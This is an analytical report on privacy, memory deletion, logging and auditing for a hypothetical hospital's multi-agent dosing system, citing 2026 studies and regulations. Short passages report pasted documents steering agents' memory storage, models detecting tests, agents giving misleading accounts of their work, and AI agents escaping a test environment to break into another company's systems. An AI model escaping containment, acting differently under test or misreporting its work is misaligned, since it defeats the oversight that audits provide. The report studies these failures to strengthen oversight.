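The last safeguard is a review before anything enters long-term memory. Software can reject fields outside the allowed set, and a person can approve proposed lessons, which should be rare enough to read properly. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) gives a good reason for this review. It reports a June and July 2026 audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, using free accounts for two invented people with 83 personal attributes each. Copilot stored 39.8% of the attributes in ordinary chats and 65.1% in chats with pasted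 documents containing words such as "remember". For Claude, the share rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. A letter from another clinic that begins "Please remember that this patient…" could have the same effect, so text inside a document should never be able to trigger storage.

### Working through a deletion request

The returning patient asks the hospital to delete "epilepsy". Article 17 of the GDPR gives him a right to erasure on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data. Exceptions include legal duties to keep data and some public health purposes. The hospital may therefore have to keep the old diagnosis in his medical record, marked as superseded, but it would struggle to explain why its agents need copies.

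Many organisations find erasure requests difficult. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, collected the experience of 764 organisations. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists backups, retention periods and the ineffective anonymisation that some organisations use instead of deletion among the recurring problems.

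Telling the agents to forget information does not reliably delete it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that language models fail to delete information even when they claim to have forgotten it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget. The study compared each conversation with a copy that lacked the request, so that a system couldn't get credit for forgetting what it had never stored. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information, resist five ways of extracting it, retain unrelated facts and remain able to learn similar ones. The best system passed on two of the 135 requests.

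That is a very strict test, but the individual failures are still informative. A simple retrieval system stored the request to forget as another message. Another system, LangMem, erased a street address that nobody had asked it to delete. When users replaced an old fact with a new one, every system running on the two stronger models gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but none was credited with resisting more than 30.5% of attempts to extract the old one. The hospital's agents could likewise name the patient's heart condition correctly and still reveal "epilepsy" when asked a differently worded question.

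So the deletion has to take place in the stores themselves, copy by copy.

| Copy | How the hospital finds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The original entry | It searches the memory stores by patient number. | It deletes the entry and any saved history of it. |
| Summaries and profiles | It follows links from each text to the material behind it. | It deletes them and writes new ones from what remains. |
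| Search indexes | It looks up the index entry for every deleted text. | It rebuilds the index. |
| Other agents' copies | It checks who received the entry or a summary, including outside companies. | It requests deletion and waits for confirmation. |
| Backups | It checks which ones predate the deletion. | It lets them expire and repeats the deletion if anyone restores one. |

The links in the second row are essential because a search for "epilepsy" would miss "history of seizures" or "avoid drugs that interact with carbamazepine". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that tools that let a user delete an entry don't pass the deletion on to summaries and indexes derived from it. Ranking old memories lower in searches doesn't help either, since the right query still finds them.

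Indexes need rebuilding because the lists of numbers in them can reveal much of the original text, and a "deleted" list may remain in the file. Deleted text can also remain in the main store. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found in *Forget the Lineage* that when the popular memory program mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table.

Ameur and colleagues planted secrets, such as a door code, in conversations that a model then summarised. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, somebody with all the files and current encryption keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets. When each item had its own key and the system destroyed the keys of the deleted messages, 67 were still recoverable, mostly from memories derived from those messages. None were recoverable with Ameur and colleagues' own method, which computes each memory's key from the keys of everything the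 model saw when writing it. Destroying one key therefore makes all the texts derived from that item unreadable, including copies in backups, and the system doesn't have to search for them. This works only if nobody has kept an earlier copy of the keys, so backups must not include them.

The method also destroys memories unrelated to the secret. If a memory draws on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. With 1% of messages deleted, that is 96% for a memory based on four messages but only 27% for one based on 130. In the tests, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of memories written from four messages at a time and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions and earlier summaries. The hospital should therefore write short, narrow memories and never record an allergy only in a memory.

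Navaie suggests sending a receipt once all the downstream systems have confirmed the deletion. The hospital should also test the result, because the on-screen list of saved memories may be incomplete. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, asking about each attribute by name revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the 83 attributes than the visible list did. They then deleted all memories and chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the right value in 26.7% of its answers, compared with 35.0% when they had deleted only the chats. Claude's rate fell from 10.1% to 0.6% and Gemini's from 10.3% to zero, although Gemini still disclosed some attributes in response to indirect prompts. The audit used two invented people and a two-day wait, so it can't distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion, but it shows why a tester should ask both directly and indirectly.

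### What the hospital cannot reliably undo

If a provider has trained a model on the hospital's messages, deleting the stored text does not remove what the model learned from it. According to draft ICO guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. A contract that forbids such training from the start is much easier to enforce than erasure.

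The same information may also remain in another source, such as an old discharge letter that mentions epilepsy. An agent that reads the letter next month may save the diagnosis again. An agent could also infer epilepsy from carbamazepine in a list of past medicines, just as it could infer bipolar disorder from lithium. The hospital can reduce this risk by marking the diagnosis as superseded wherever it appears in the record and barring agents from saving superseded facts.

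The hospital also can't recall every copy that has left its systems. It can ask a family doctor or an outside company to delete a letter, but it can't check every inbox, and a receptionist who has read the diagnosis may remember it.

Deleting a memory also does not undo earlier decisions based on it. If the medication agent ruled out the best blood thinner in March because of carbamazepine, deleting that memory in June does not change the prescription. Before deleting a memory, the hospital should list the recommendations that relied on it and have a physician review them.

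## What logs should record and for how long

A hospital can list the recommendations that relied on a deleted memory only if a log shows what each agent read. That log may repeat the very fact the patient asked the hospital to delete. Better oversight therefore seems to mean less privacy, and the argument for this has three premises:

1. Nobody can check an override without records.
2. The records have to be full, with every prompt and inter-agent message.
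3. Full records hold a great deal of personal data.

Checks need records, because few physicians could say in September what a screen showed them in March, but it is doubtful that the records have to be full. Full records hold a great deal of personal data. In the invented case of the 82-year-old, the agents exchange ten messages before the coordinator writes its recommendation, and five of those carry the packet of extracts from her record. If the packet includes the 1998 psychiatric letter, a log of every message will contain the letter at least five times.

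### What each check needs

| Check | What the log must show | Does it need text about the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the override took effect everywhere | The physician's dose, the pharmacy's dose, and when each dependent task ended | No |
| Whether she had time to judge | When the advice appeared and when she decided | No |
| Whether the agents relied on one source | The identifier and version of each document an agent used | No |
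| Whether a dissenting agent gave way | Each agent's dose before and after conferring | No |
| Whether physicians catch seeded errors | The advice, the final dose and a list of the seeded cases | No |
| Whether an agent received data outside its allowed set | Field names, plus the message itself if it is free text | Often |
| Why the advice was wrong | The documents and the agents' messages | Yes |

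Checks on the override itself mostly need times, codes and identifiers. An investigator who wants to see the old weight can look it up in the patient record, which the hospital keeps anyway. The log must also identify the version of that record, because someone may have corrected it since.

Checking for privacy leaks requires more of the patient's data than checking overrides, because a list of field names would miss leaks that restate a protected fact in other words, which were common in AgentLeak. But the hospital can read a random sample of messages instead of keeping them all. If 300 sampled cases contain no leak, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of cases have one, provided the readers would have noticed any leak.

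Errors are harder to investigate if the logs omit the full text of the agents' messages. The source documents still exist, but a model may write something different if the hospital reruns the case, so the original messages are the only evidence of what the agents told one another.

### A log entry for one override

The hospital can therefore divide its log into an event record, which shows what happened, and a content record, which holds the text. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a chain of records from the source data to the effects of a decision, with minimum fields for each stage and one entry for each handoff between agents. In the hospital, the ten messages make ten entries, the recommendation is the eleventh, and the physician's override is the twelfth:

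| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and entry number | 7F3A, 12 |
| Advice on screen | 14:02:10, display version 4 (weight and date visible) |
| Decision | 14:08:20 |
| Versions | Coordinator 3.2, retrieval agent 2.8, guideline edition 5 |
| Source of the weight | Document W-88, version 1 |
| Opinions before conferring | Heart, kidney and medication agents: full dose |
| Final advice | Full dose |
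| Human action | Physician P-07 changed it to half dose |
| Reason | "Outdated data", from a fixed list |
| Effects | Leaflet task ended 14:08:24; letter withdrawn 14:08:26; pharmacy system shows half dose 14:08:31 |
| Content | Location and fingerprint of the encrypted file |

The entry leaves out the patient's name, both weights and the psychiatric letter. The log should also record when an expected change does not occur, for example if the leaflet task were still running at 14:09. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated for comment in May 2026, counts this as an event.

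Each part of the log then gets its own rules. The periods below are only an illustration.

| | Event record | Content record |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Times, versions, identifiers, advice and human action | Extracts from the patient record, prompts, messages and opinions |
| Who may open it | The patient-safety team, and each physician for her own entries | Two named people together, for one case and with a recorded reason |
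| How long it lasts | Two years | 30 days, or until an investigation of the case ends |

The event record is kept longer than the content because harm can appear late. An overdose may cause a bleed within weeks, but a stroke that a higher dose would have prevented may come a year later. Because the content is deleted after 30 days, if an error comes to light in the third month, investigators will know which weight the agents used but not why the reviewer raised no objection.

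The event record is still personal data, because a look-up table connects case 7F3A to the patient and the entry contains her drug and dose. The reason comes from a fixed list because free text could reveal more, such as "far thinner than in her psychiatric file".

### Duties to keep and duties to delete

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, these records are meant to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not mention overrides or full messages. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, and their logs must identify the people who verified a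 match. The article therefore does not expressly require the hospital to name its physicians in the log.

Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Paragraph 6 on the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles allow for different rules in EU or national law, particularly data protection law. If the provider and the hospital each control a full set of logs, patients' data will be stored twice, so their contract should specify which logs each will keep.

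If the dosing system counts as a high-risk medical device, these duties will bind the hospital and the system's provider from 2 August 2028. The GDPR's storage limitation already applies. It lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, and it sets no fixed period. Until August 2028, the hospital therefore needs a reason for keeping a log other than the AI Act's six-month requirement, such as investigating injuries. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendment took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

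The 30-day limit on content could become a problem in 2028. Article 26 covers logs that the system generates automatically and doesn't distinguish a time stamp from a full message. If the content record counts as part of those logs, 30 days is too short unless data protection law provides otherwise, and it is unclear from the article whether a general principle such as storage limitation is enough. The hospital could keep all the content for six months in encrypted form, or have the provider set up the system to record full messages only for a random sample and for cases that a physician overrides or flags. The second option seems better because the system would record far less text, though investigators would have no messages to examine if everyone accepted a wrong recommendation and the case wasn't in the sample.

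Technical standards may eventually settle such details, but the relevant ones aren't ready. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that CEN's draft, which builds on it, was out for comment. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems published by then concerned quality management. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, so its wording will matter.

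The drafts support parts of the hospital's design. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German engineering association, the December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 included human interventions among the triggers for logging and did not require organisations to keep every log indefinitely. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, CEN wants organisations to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. For a blood thinner, that would be well over six months. However, CEN defines traceability more narrowly than the hospital needs. Under that definition, the log has to let an authority or the provider verify that the system worked like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could meet that requirement without showing how long a physician had to read the advice.

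### Deleting text without breaking the log

An investigator also has to trust that nobody has rewritten the log after an injury. A common protection is the hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from any piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Here H is the function that computes the fingerprint, or hash. If somebody later changes "full dose" to "half dose" in entry 11, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 12. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the hospital should send the newest hash to an outside body at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. An intruder could then rewrite only the last hour without detection. The chain does not prove that the entries are true or complete, and it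 will look intact even if the software never records an override.

Removing text from the chain looks like tampering, so the software keeps the content outside it. It encrypts each case's content with a separate key and puts only the hash of the encrypted file into the event record. After 30 days it destroys the key. Nobody can read the file any more, but its hash remains and every link in the chain still matches.

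The hash has to be computed from the encrypted file, not the original text. There are only 1,701 possible weights between 30 and 200 kg in steps of 100 grams, so if the log contained the hash of a weight alone, anyone could hash them all and see which one matched. The hospital should also delete the encrypted file once the key is gone, in case someone breaks the encryption years later.

Event records must expire as well. The hospital can start each month's chain with the last hash of the previous month's. After two years, it deletes a month's entries and keeps only their final hash, which is all the later chains need.

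Some personal data may survive these measures. Until the event record expires, a colleague with the appointment diary could work out who was with P-07 at 14:02, even if the hospital has deleted the line linking the patient to case 7F3A. An investigator may have exported the messages, and the company that runs the model may have its own log of the prompts. Any keys left in a backup would make the content readable again, and Ameur and colleagues' method for agent memory has the same weakness.

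### A deletion date that a court suspended

A court order can keep logs in existence past their deletion date, even when the deletion technology works. OpenAI normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. The New York Times sued the company for copyright infringement in late 2023, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of the evidence of infringement.

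In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI, a party to the lawsuit, calls the demand an overreach. It says the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, paid or free, and businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. Businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

Judge Wang ended the general duty to preserve data on 9 October 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. Under a deal between the parties, OpenAI could delete new data normally from 26 September onward. It still had to keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep future outputs from certain agreed accounts. OpenAI describes the stored material as limited data from April to September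 2025, accessible only to a small legal and security team. A conversation that an American user deleted in May 2025, expecting it to be gone by the end of June, could therefore still exist in October.

The publishers also sought older conversations, a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand these over, and a district judge upheld her orders in January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she relied on: a sample in place of tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties use the material. In March she ordered the production of another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI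 President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

A company can get into trouble for deleting too much as well as for keeping too much. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the publishers have accused the company of deleting conversation logs and asked the court to penalise it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The case was still awaiting a ruling in November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

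A European hospital would face different rules from an American company in a copyright suit, but an injured patient's claim could also oblige it to preserve evidence. The hospital would then have to stop destroying keys, so it needs a way to suspend deletion only for the cases in dispute. It should also tell patients that a legal claim can extend the 30 days. Only the zero-retention customers were dependably protected, because there was nothing to preserve. This is another reason to record full messages for only a sample of cases.

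### Logs that measure the staff

The sample entry also contains information about the physician. It shows that P-07 took just over six minutes on a case the hospital expects her to close in four. Over a year, such entries show how quickly she works, how often she disagrees with the agents, and what time of night she starts accepting all their advice.

The AEPD lists profiling of agents' users as a threat and pseudonyms for users as one possible measure. The draft international standard, as VDE summarises it, includes user identifiers only "where privacy permits". Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system to which the workers will be subject. It is debatable whether a physician is "subject to" a tool that advises her on a patient, but this is much harder to deny if the hospital uses the tool's log to assess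 her.

To test the system, the hospital needs to know which decisions came from the same physician, but it can use a code such as "P-07" instead of a name. Pooled results can show that a new display hides the weight or that night shifts are too busy.

The log is poorly suited to ranking individual physicians, which would also require it to record names. In daily work nobody marks which recommendations were wrong, so a manager would have to rank physicians by speed or override rate, and neither measures judgement. Even if someone did mark the errors, each physician would see too few of them for a reliable ranking. Suppose that twelve equally good physicians each handle 1,000 cases a year, that 2% of the recommendations are wrong, and that each physician has a 70% chance of catching each error. Each would see about 20 errors, and the highest and lowest shares of errors caught would differ by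 about 33 percentage points on average through luck alone.

There are reasons to give clinicians individual feedback. Penda Health's clinicians left fewer serious alerts unresolved after a set of changes that included rankings, though nobody can tell how much the rankings contributed. The hospital should also keep some way to identify a physician who consistently misses wrong doses, because she is a danger to patients.

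A reasonable compromise is for the patient-safety team, not line managers, to hold the list that links pseudonyms to names. The team could look up a name after an injury, or when a physician does far worse than her colleagues in a test with enough seeded errors. Its first response should be retraining. In a small department, managers can often work out from the rota who P-07 is, so they should see only pooled figures. A physician should be able to obtain her own log entries. If a patient sues her, they may be her best evidence of what the screen showed and how long she spent checking it.

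## How an audit can check override and privacy together

The hospital writes and stores its own logs, so a patient or a court has to trust the hospital that they are accurate until an outsider checks them. An audit is a structured check of whether a system meets stated requirements, done by someone other than the system's operator. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, treats accountability as the purpose of an audit, so someone still has to answer for the result after the auditor has measured how well the system performs.

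### How an audit differs from other checks

The department that runs the agents can test internally by seeding errors to see whether its own physicians catch them. This is useful, but nobody outside will know if the department drops a test that went badly.

Monitoring is continuous and usually internal. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers: people who correct individual outputs as they appear, developers who watch for declining accuracy over many cases, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. Compliance officers are the closest to auditors, but they work for the hospital.

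Certification is an outside body's confirmation that something meets a standard. AI certification usually covers an organisation's management system, according to the IEC (2025), an international standards body. A hospital could be certified for having a sound procedure for reviewing overrides, even if its physicians seldom caught a wrong dose.

### Who can audit, and what they need to see

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's audit would get a 0, despite the auditor's legal powers, if the auditor checked the hospital's agents with the same language model they use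 and relied on the agents' own account of their work.

They also calculate the probability that each audit will find and report a fault the system missed. The table gives each audit's lowest probability across four kinds of fault.

| Auditor | AI tools and evidence | Chance of finding and reporting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Same model family, provider's logs | 0% |
| External firm | Same model family, tamper-evident logs | 8.9% |
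| Internal team | Unrelated tools, evidence from protected hardware | 51.6% |
| External firm | Unrelated tools, evidence from protected hardware | 77.3% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator | Unrelated tools, evidence from protected hardware | 85.9% |

These percentages follow from assumed values, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, so they are not evidence about real audits. But they illustrate how hiring an outside firm could achieve little if the firm's software has the same blind spots as the agents. The hospital can easily avoid this problem by having a pharmacist or a short, ordinary program work out each dose from the guideline.

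The auditor also needs criteria before she starts. Some come from law, such as the GDPR's data minimisation rule. The hospital has to set others itself, because no law specifies the share of wrong doses that physicians must catch. The hospital and the auditor might agree that physicians should catch at least 70% of planted errors, that every dependent task should stop within 30 seconds of an override, and that no agent should receive a field outside its allowed set.

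| Access | What the auditor can check | What she would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the final advice is right and free of unneeded data | Leaks in messages and memory, and tasks that continue after an override |
| Logs | When each task stopped and which documents each agent read | Anything the software didn't record |
| A test copy | How agents and physicians handle planted errors | The everyday workload, and any difference between the copy and the live system |
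| Interviews with staff | Whether physicians feel free to disagree, and what managers say about delays | Habits that staff don't notice or won't admit |

A joint audit needs the last three. It probably doesn't need access to the models' internal calculations, which companies are most reluctant to grant. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this access helps. They trained small detector programs for three auditing tasks, and varied how much of the model each detector could see, how many queries it had and how large it was.

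More queries and a larger detector helped more than inside access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, but inside access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. In the third task, spotting lies by language models, most of the benefit usually came from the first internal layer the detector could see. Those detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on but only 0.67 on average on new kinds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

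The hospital audit is mostly about what people do and where data travels. If the provider won't open its models, the auditor can therefore reasonably ask for more test cases instead. That trade would not work if she suspected the provider of preparing a special version for her, since more queries to the wrong system tell her little about the right one. (The first two experiments used small classifiers, and none of the three measured the value of logs, so this is an extrapolation.)

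### One audit of the hospital system

The auditor checks that a test copy of the system uses the same models, instructions and filters as the live version, then loads it with 300 invented patients. Twelve physicians handle 25 patients each, with their usual screens and four minutes per case. Five of each physician's cases contain a planted error. The same cases provide 300 traces for the privacy check and 60 errors for the override check, enough errors to estimate a pooled hit rate of 70% to within about 12 percentage points.

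Each sensitive field in each record carries its own marker, as in AgentLeak. Patient 017 is a copy of the 82-year-old with two weights. Her psychiatric letter comes from "Harrowmere Clinic", which appears in no other record, so if the name turns up in a message, the auditor knows whose data leaked and from which document. The markers should look ordinary, because Goyal and colleagues note that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and a code such as "CANARY-017" would be an obvious clue.

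The physician notices that the weight is two years old and halves the dose. The auditor then follows that override to every agent. She reads the record of what each agent received and did, because an agent's own explanation can be misleading. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* that, with one older model, agents' statements about who was responsible for a joint outcome had little to do with how far the agents had adapted to their partners.

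Next she searches every channel for markers. El Yagoubi and colleagues list seven, which make a convenient checklist. The results below are invented.

| Channel | Did the override arrive? | Were there markers outside the allowed set? |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | Yes, it shows half the dose. | No |
| Messages between agents | Yes, all three specialists received the new weight. | Yes, the scheduling agent received the new weight too. |
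| Requests to tools | Yes, the new guideline search uses 58 kg. | No |
| Results from tools | Yes, the new packet contains last week's weight. | Yes, the packet still includes the Harrowmere letter. |
| Shared memory | Yes, the old weight has the label "outdated". | No |
| Logs | Yes, with the time and the reason. | No |
| Files | No, the leaflet still lists the full dose. | No |

Separate override and privacy audits could easily miss the fault in the second row. The system sent the correction to every agent to make sure the override took effect, which gave the scheduling agent a weight it did not need. An override auditor would have approved of the broadcast as thorough, and a privacy auditor who tested only cases with nothing to correct would never have triggered it.

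The auditor then writes to the hospital as patient 017 and asks it to delete the psychiatric admission from the agents' memories. When the hospital confirms the deletion, she searches every remaining copy for "Harrowmere" and for restatements such as "previous inpatient care", and asks the agents about the admission directly and indirectly. She also reruns the dosing case, because the agents may go back to 66 kg if the deletion erased the correction along with the letter. Finally, she restores last week's backup in the test copy to see whether the letter reappears and whether the correction is still there.

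The auditor also samples real cases, because invented patients can't show what physicians do in routine practice. Suppose the agents made 10,000 recommendations last year and physicians overrode 200 of them. A random sample of 200 cases would contain about four overrides, so she draws 100 overrides and 100 agreements separately. A pharmacist works out the right dose for each patient without knowing what the agents or the physician chose.

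The agreements matter because they include every error that a physician missed. If one of the 100 sampled agreements is wrong, the best estimate is 98 missed errors among the year's 9,800 agreements, with a 95% interval of 2 to about 530. The sample can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out.

### What a clean result proves

If the auditor finds no leak in the 300 traces, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, because a true rate of 1% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This is the same limit as for the hospital's own sample of messages. For any clean sample of n independent traces, the limit is roughly 3/n. In a hospital with 20,000 cases a year, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 200 leaks, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean traces.

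The calculation is valid only if the traces are independent. If the auditor had run each of 30 patients' records ten times, and each record either always leaked or never did, she would have only 30 independent observations and a limit of about 10%.

It also assumes that the search finds every leak. In AgentLeak, most of the detected leaks were restatements that only a language model picked up. An auditor who searched for exact markers would catch perhaps 18% of leaks, so she could claim only that the rate is below about 5.5%. She can test her search by having a colleague hide known leaks, some of them reworded, among harmless passages in a copy of the logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report false alarms together with the share of faults found, because a tool that flags everything finds every fault.

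An audit can also find no problems because the files it checks are incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that a company monitoring 3,413 web addresses had to exclude 82 because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped reading at exactly its limit of about eight megabytes. A fingerprint of such a file is genuine but covers only the beginning of the content. The auditor should state for each log whether she read all of it, which cases it came from and what she left out.

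The result applies only to the kinds of cases tested. If the 300 patients fall into six groups of 50, the limit for each group is about 6%. If all 300 patients need blood thinners, the audit provides no direct evidence about lithium patients.

### When privacy and override conflict

Dates help identify people, so a hospital might install a filter that strips them from everything the agents pass on. The physician's screen would then show "weight: 66 kg" with no sign that the figure is two years old. A privacy auditor would find nothing wrong with this filter, although it hides the one detail that would lead the physician to overrule the agents.

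A change that improves override can also weaken privacy. To help physicians find outdated values, the hospital might add a panel that shows every document and message behind a recommendation. Physicians might then catch more wrong doses, and an auditor who checked only override would approve. But the panel would also display the Harrowmere letter on a ward computer that students, porters and the patient's daughter can see.

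A workable rule is to ask whether a different value in a field could change the right decision. If it could, the person who decides should see the field in the least revealing form that still lets her check it. Otherwise, the screen should leave the field out but let her open it through a logged request. Under this rule, the physician would not see the letter. She would see the weight as "66 kg, two years old", which is enough for her purpose and less revealing than the exact date.

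Displaying more information doesn't guarantee that physicians will catch more errors. When it's unclear whether a field matters, the hospital can test physicians on seeded errors with and without it, and keep it on the screen only if they catch more errors with it.

The rule is hardest to apply to documents with mixed content. If the psychiatric letter also records a bleed, the screen could show only "serious bleed after surgery, 1998", but a person or program must read the whole letter to extract that line. For a drug as dangerous as a blood thinner, that loss of privacy seems justified, provided that a single agent reads the letter and passes on nothing else.

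Each repair can also undo the other, so the auditor should run both checks again after any change to a filter or a screen.

### The auditor as a privacy risk

An auditor who copies a year of messages to her own laptop may expose more patient data than any other leak in the hospital. Test data avoids this risk because its patients, such as patient 017, are fictional. It works for the marker search and the deletion request, but it can't replace the sample of real cases.

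On-site access lets the auditor read real cases without taking copies away, but the organisation under audit controls the visit. Goyal and colleagues describe an example from 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. Such terms protect secrets well but leave little room to investigate unexpected findings.

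Auditors can review redacted samples off site, but whoever redacts them can remove the evidence. A hospital that blacked out every date would hide from the auditor that the recorded weight was old, just as the filter hid this from the physician.

A combination seems best for the invented hospital. The auditor uses invented patients wherever she can and reads the real sample on site. She chooses the cases herself and doesn't have to submit her questions beforehand. She takes away only counts and a few redacted extracts, after comparing some of these with the originals. She also needs her own allowed set and deletion date, and she must not paste patients' messages into an outside AI service for summarising.

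### Mandatory audits in New York City

New York City has the best-documented experience with compulsory AI audits, though in hiring rather than medicine. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city's Local Law 144 was the first in the world to require that bias audits of commercial algorithms be commissioned and published. Since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

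The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The audit doesn't have to check whether a recruiter can overrule the tool or which personal data the tool reads. Even on bias, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists problems with the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the metrics. Both authors work for a firm that sells auditing software.

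Override affects which tools need an audit. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, New York City's hiring law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one minor factor is exempt. In practice, an employer that only claims its recruiters do this is also exempt, unless somebody checks how they decide.

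In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 during the law's first two years. The city relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline posing as complainants. Three quarters of their calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

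The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody has confirmed. These concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Because all 32 companies had published something, the comparison can't show how many employers ignored the law altogether.

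The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why so few people complain or to investigate all the potential violations. Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning the law firm WilmerHale sent to clients in November, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new data division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

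### Standards for auditors

The main international standard for AI auditors is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. According to ISO (2025), it sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It should make certificates more consistent, but it covers the competence of certifiers, so a hospital can't expect it to set a minimum hit rate for physicians. Langer and colleagues mention a separate standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was still a committee draft when they wrote in 2025.

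Ghanem and Al-Bander criticise a 2026 British risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI for being vague on the points that matter to an auditor. The toolkit recommends testing by people independent of the project team and keeping logs that make a system auditable, but it doesn't specify how independent the testers should be or how much a log proves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes ways to audit leading AI companies. It has no official force, but much of it would suit a hospital. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Auditors would state in each report its scope and how much assurance it gives.

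### The paperwork objection

Sceptics can argue that compulsory audits produce documents without making systems safer. The organisation under audit usually pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to choose tests the organisation will pass. The published report then reassures people even though nobody has improved the system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* calls this "audit washing" and warns that an audit can comply with a standard without achieving what the standard's creators intended. New York's experience fits the objection well, since employers published audits with apparent defects and the city approved nearly all of them.

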